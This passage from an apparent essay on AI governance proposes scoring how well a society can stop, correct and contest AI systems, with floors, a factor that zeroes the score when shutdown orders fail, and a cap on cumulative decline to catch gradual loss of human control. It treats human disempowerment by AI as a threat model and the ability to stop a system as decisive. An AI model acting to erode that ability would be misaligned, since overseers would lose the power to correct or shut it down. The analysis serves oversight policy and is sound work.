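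Not every measure needs a floor. Collier and Adcock suggest a way to choose which ones do by describing cases in which the lack of one feature of democracy cancels the meaning of the others. In Chile and El Salvador, for example, elections were relatively free, but the armed forces kept so much power that the elected governments could not fully govern, and some scholars refused to call the countries democracies. Where elected presidents often bypassed the legislature, most scholars treated this only as a weakness, and elections still decided who held power.

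For AI, a working means of intervention has this cancelling effect. A simplified score might be:

score = (speed + breadth + contestability) × W

W is 1 if an order to stop or correct the system works, and 0 if it doesn't. When W is 0, it doesn't matter how quickly officials give the order or how many of them can give it. A low contestable share is bad for the people whose claims the system refuses, but it doesn't make a fast shutdown useless. A society may still want to set a minimum share for fairness.

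A floor also has to be well above the point of no return, because people need time to react once control drops below the floor. Suppose the benefits office needs at least 8 clerks to be able to recover within three years. It loses 40 clerks a year to retirement, and the government would take two years to start training more. The floor should then be at least 88 clerks (8 + 2 × 40). If the government waited until only 8 were left, all of them would have retired before the training began.

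Floors also create problems. Suppose a government requires that people can contest at least 50% of the decisions of any medical AI system. It might have to reject a system that would save 1,000 lives a year because people could contest only 49% of its decisions. A company whose customers can contest 90% of decisions might let the figure slip to 51%, knowing it would still pass. The first problem is a reason to have few floors and to allow temporary exceptions that a government must justify in public, and the second is a reason to keep publishing the scores.

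Officials also need a rule for results so close to a floor that the measurement can't show which side a system is on. They could let a deployment go ahead under close monitoring if it is easy to reverse, and otherwise make the developer wait for better evidence. Developers would usually have to wait before publishing a model's weights, because publication is hard to reverse.

### Steps too small to object to

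Philosophers have puzzled over gradual change since ancient Greece. If removing one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap, then someone could remove grains one at a time until only one was left, and it would still be a heap. An office's ability to work without AI raises the same puzzle. Dismissing one clerk out of 1,000 doesn't end that ability, and neither does dismissing the next, but dismissing all 1,000 plainly does.

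Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with this reasoning. Timothy Williamson argues there is an exact number of grains at which a heap stops being a heap, although nobody can know it. Others believe there is a range of borderline cases and no exact number. On either view, the practical danger is that a manager who asks only whether the next dismissal will make a difference may approve them all.

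Stix and colleagues recognise this danger, calling loss of control a "creeping problem" because it may be hard to say when people lost it. But they left human disempowerment out of their taxonomy as too uncertain, so its three categories don't cover a society that gives up control gradually without any damaging event.

Suppose a society's composite score starts at 0.80 and falls by 0.01 each quarter, as offices dismiss staff and officials check fewer decisions. Auditors can measure the score only to within 0.03, so they can't show that it fell in any particular quarter. After ten years the score is 0.40.

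| Society | Scores alone | Test alone, with a pass mark of 0.5 | Scores with floors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering | 0.30 and rising | Fail | Passes the floor; 0.30 and rising |
| Unable to recover | 0.30 and falling | Fail | Fails on reversibility; 0.30 and falling |
| Giving up control in small steps | A slow fall from 0.80 to 0.40 | Pass for seven and a half years, then fail | Depends on what the floors limit |

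The test gives no warning for more than seven years. When the society fails, the latest step is as small as the others, so its government can complain that a trivial change turned a pass into a fail, and may persuade people to lower the pass mark.

People can see the decline from scores alone if they compare each result with the starting point and not just with the previous quarter. After two years the total fall is 0.08, well outside the margin of error. But each government can say that most of the decline happened under other governments, and none has to act on it.

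A floor on a single measure may also miss the decline until late, because the losses are spread across several measures. A limit on the total fall would work better. Suppose the law required a public vote before the score could drop more than 0.10 below its level in a fixed year. The society would reach that limit after two and a half years, give or take about nine months for measurement error, with its score still around 0.70. A limit of 0.09 or 0.12 would work about as well, so this line is partly arbitrary too. But people would have to judge the whole decline while they still had plenty of control, instead of one harmless-looking step at a time.

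The starting year has to be hard to change. If every new government could reset it, four governments in a row could each allow a fall of 0.10, and the society would still end up at 0.40 without a vote.

Voters might also approve every further decline in control because the AI systems work well and cost less. A measure of control can't determine whether they are right, but it should still record the decline. If a decision to depend more heavily on AI can't be reversed, the voters who made it have also decided for every later generation. This is a good reason to require a minimum level of reversibility, even when most people would accept less.
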